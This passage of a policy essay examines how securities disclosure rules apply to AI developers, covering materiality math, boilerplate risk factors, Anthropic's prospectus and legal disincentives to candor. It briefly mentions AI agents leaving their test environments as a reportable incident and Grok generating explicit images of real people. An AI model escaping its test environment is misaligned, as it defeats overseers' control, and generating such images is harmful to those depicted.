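His examples show how hard a Public Risk Statement would be to write. They include people whom a Dutch algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor who relied too much on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labeled disturbing text. The Kenyan case involved OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the Dutch one happened before Anthropic had a product. A company can reasonably refuse to answer for harm that other companies' systems caused. A workable statement would need a rule for which company answers for which harms, especially when a customer has built its own product on a developer's model.

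Chakravorti's basic complaint is sound, though, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that criminals use a developer's model in an attack that costs the public $10 billion, and that the developer would end up paying $500 million of this. The public's expected loss is $500 million a year, while the developer's is

0.05 × $500 million = $25 million a year.

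That is 2.5 percent of the value of a $1 billion developer and roughly 0.001 percent of the value of a $2 trillion one. Materiality doesn't depend on numbers alone, but the larger developer could more easily conclude that it doesn't have to disclose the danger, even though the public faces the same risk from both.

The reasoning also fails for the most extreme harms. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so bankruptcy and human extinction count as the same loss. Companies may also treat rules that protect the public as a danger to investors. For example, SpaceX warned that California's and New York's laws on frontier models could force it to change or drop features, including Grok's less restrained modes. This is a proper risk factor because such a change could reduce revenue, but someone whose face appears in an explicit image that Grok generated would see the change as a benefit.

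### Boilerplate, cost and candor

Critics of mandatory disclosure expect it to produce more generic text. Earlier studies of annual reports support this view, since companies wrote more about AI every year without becoming much more specific. Companies could make the problem worse by copying each other's wording. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word the risk of ending civilization. Anthropic's lawyers have since published their wording, and OpenAI's lawyers can borrow from it.

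Atkins and his supporters conclude that the SEC should avoid checklists. FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Touts Open-Minded Approach to AI* praises his approach for encouraging meaningful transparency. But companies wrote the generic passages under the flexible rules that Atkins defends. A requirement to report how many times an agent left its test environment would be harder to satisfy with boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues note that SEC staff have also regularly written to companies to request specifics about AI. The staff do not review private offering memoranda in this way.

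The direct cost of reporting would matter little to a developer that raises tens of billions of dollars, but it would be a heavier burden for a company that had just passed the $1 billion cap. Atkins worries that such burdens discourage companies from going public. Disclosure could also help competitors and attackers. The cybersecurity rule partly addresses this by letting companies leave out technical details that would hinder fixing a flaw, and delay a report if the attorney general finds that immediate disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. A rule on AI incidents could include the same exceptions.

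The effect on candor is a more serious concern. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic feared plaintiffs could use its public warnings about AI against it in court. According to Newsbeast, the company also feared political retaliation for its views on safety, including investigations, selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. It has reason to worry, because its court fight over the Pentagon's supply chain label was still unresolved when it published the prospectus. A district court had largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

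Warnings usually protect a company from liability, because courts often dismiss claims over an optimistic forecast if the company spelled out what could go wrong. Disclosing a test result or a count of incidents instead increases its legal risk. This helps explain why a prospectus can contain 93 pages of risk factors but little evidence of what the developer does about them. Extending the same rules to OpenAI would probably produce a similar document.

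Lawmakers could reduce the imbalance by requiring companies to disclose particular facts, so that a company could not avoid liability by leaving them out. They could also protect honest reporting, as a well-drafted contract can. The cybersecurity rule offers a narrow protection of this kind. A company that files its 8-K late does not face a Rule 10b-5 claim for the delay alone, though it can still face one for a false statement.
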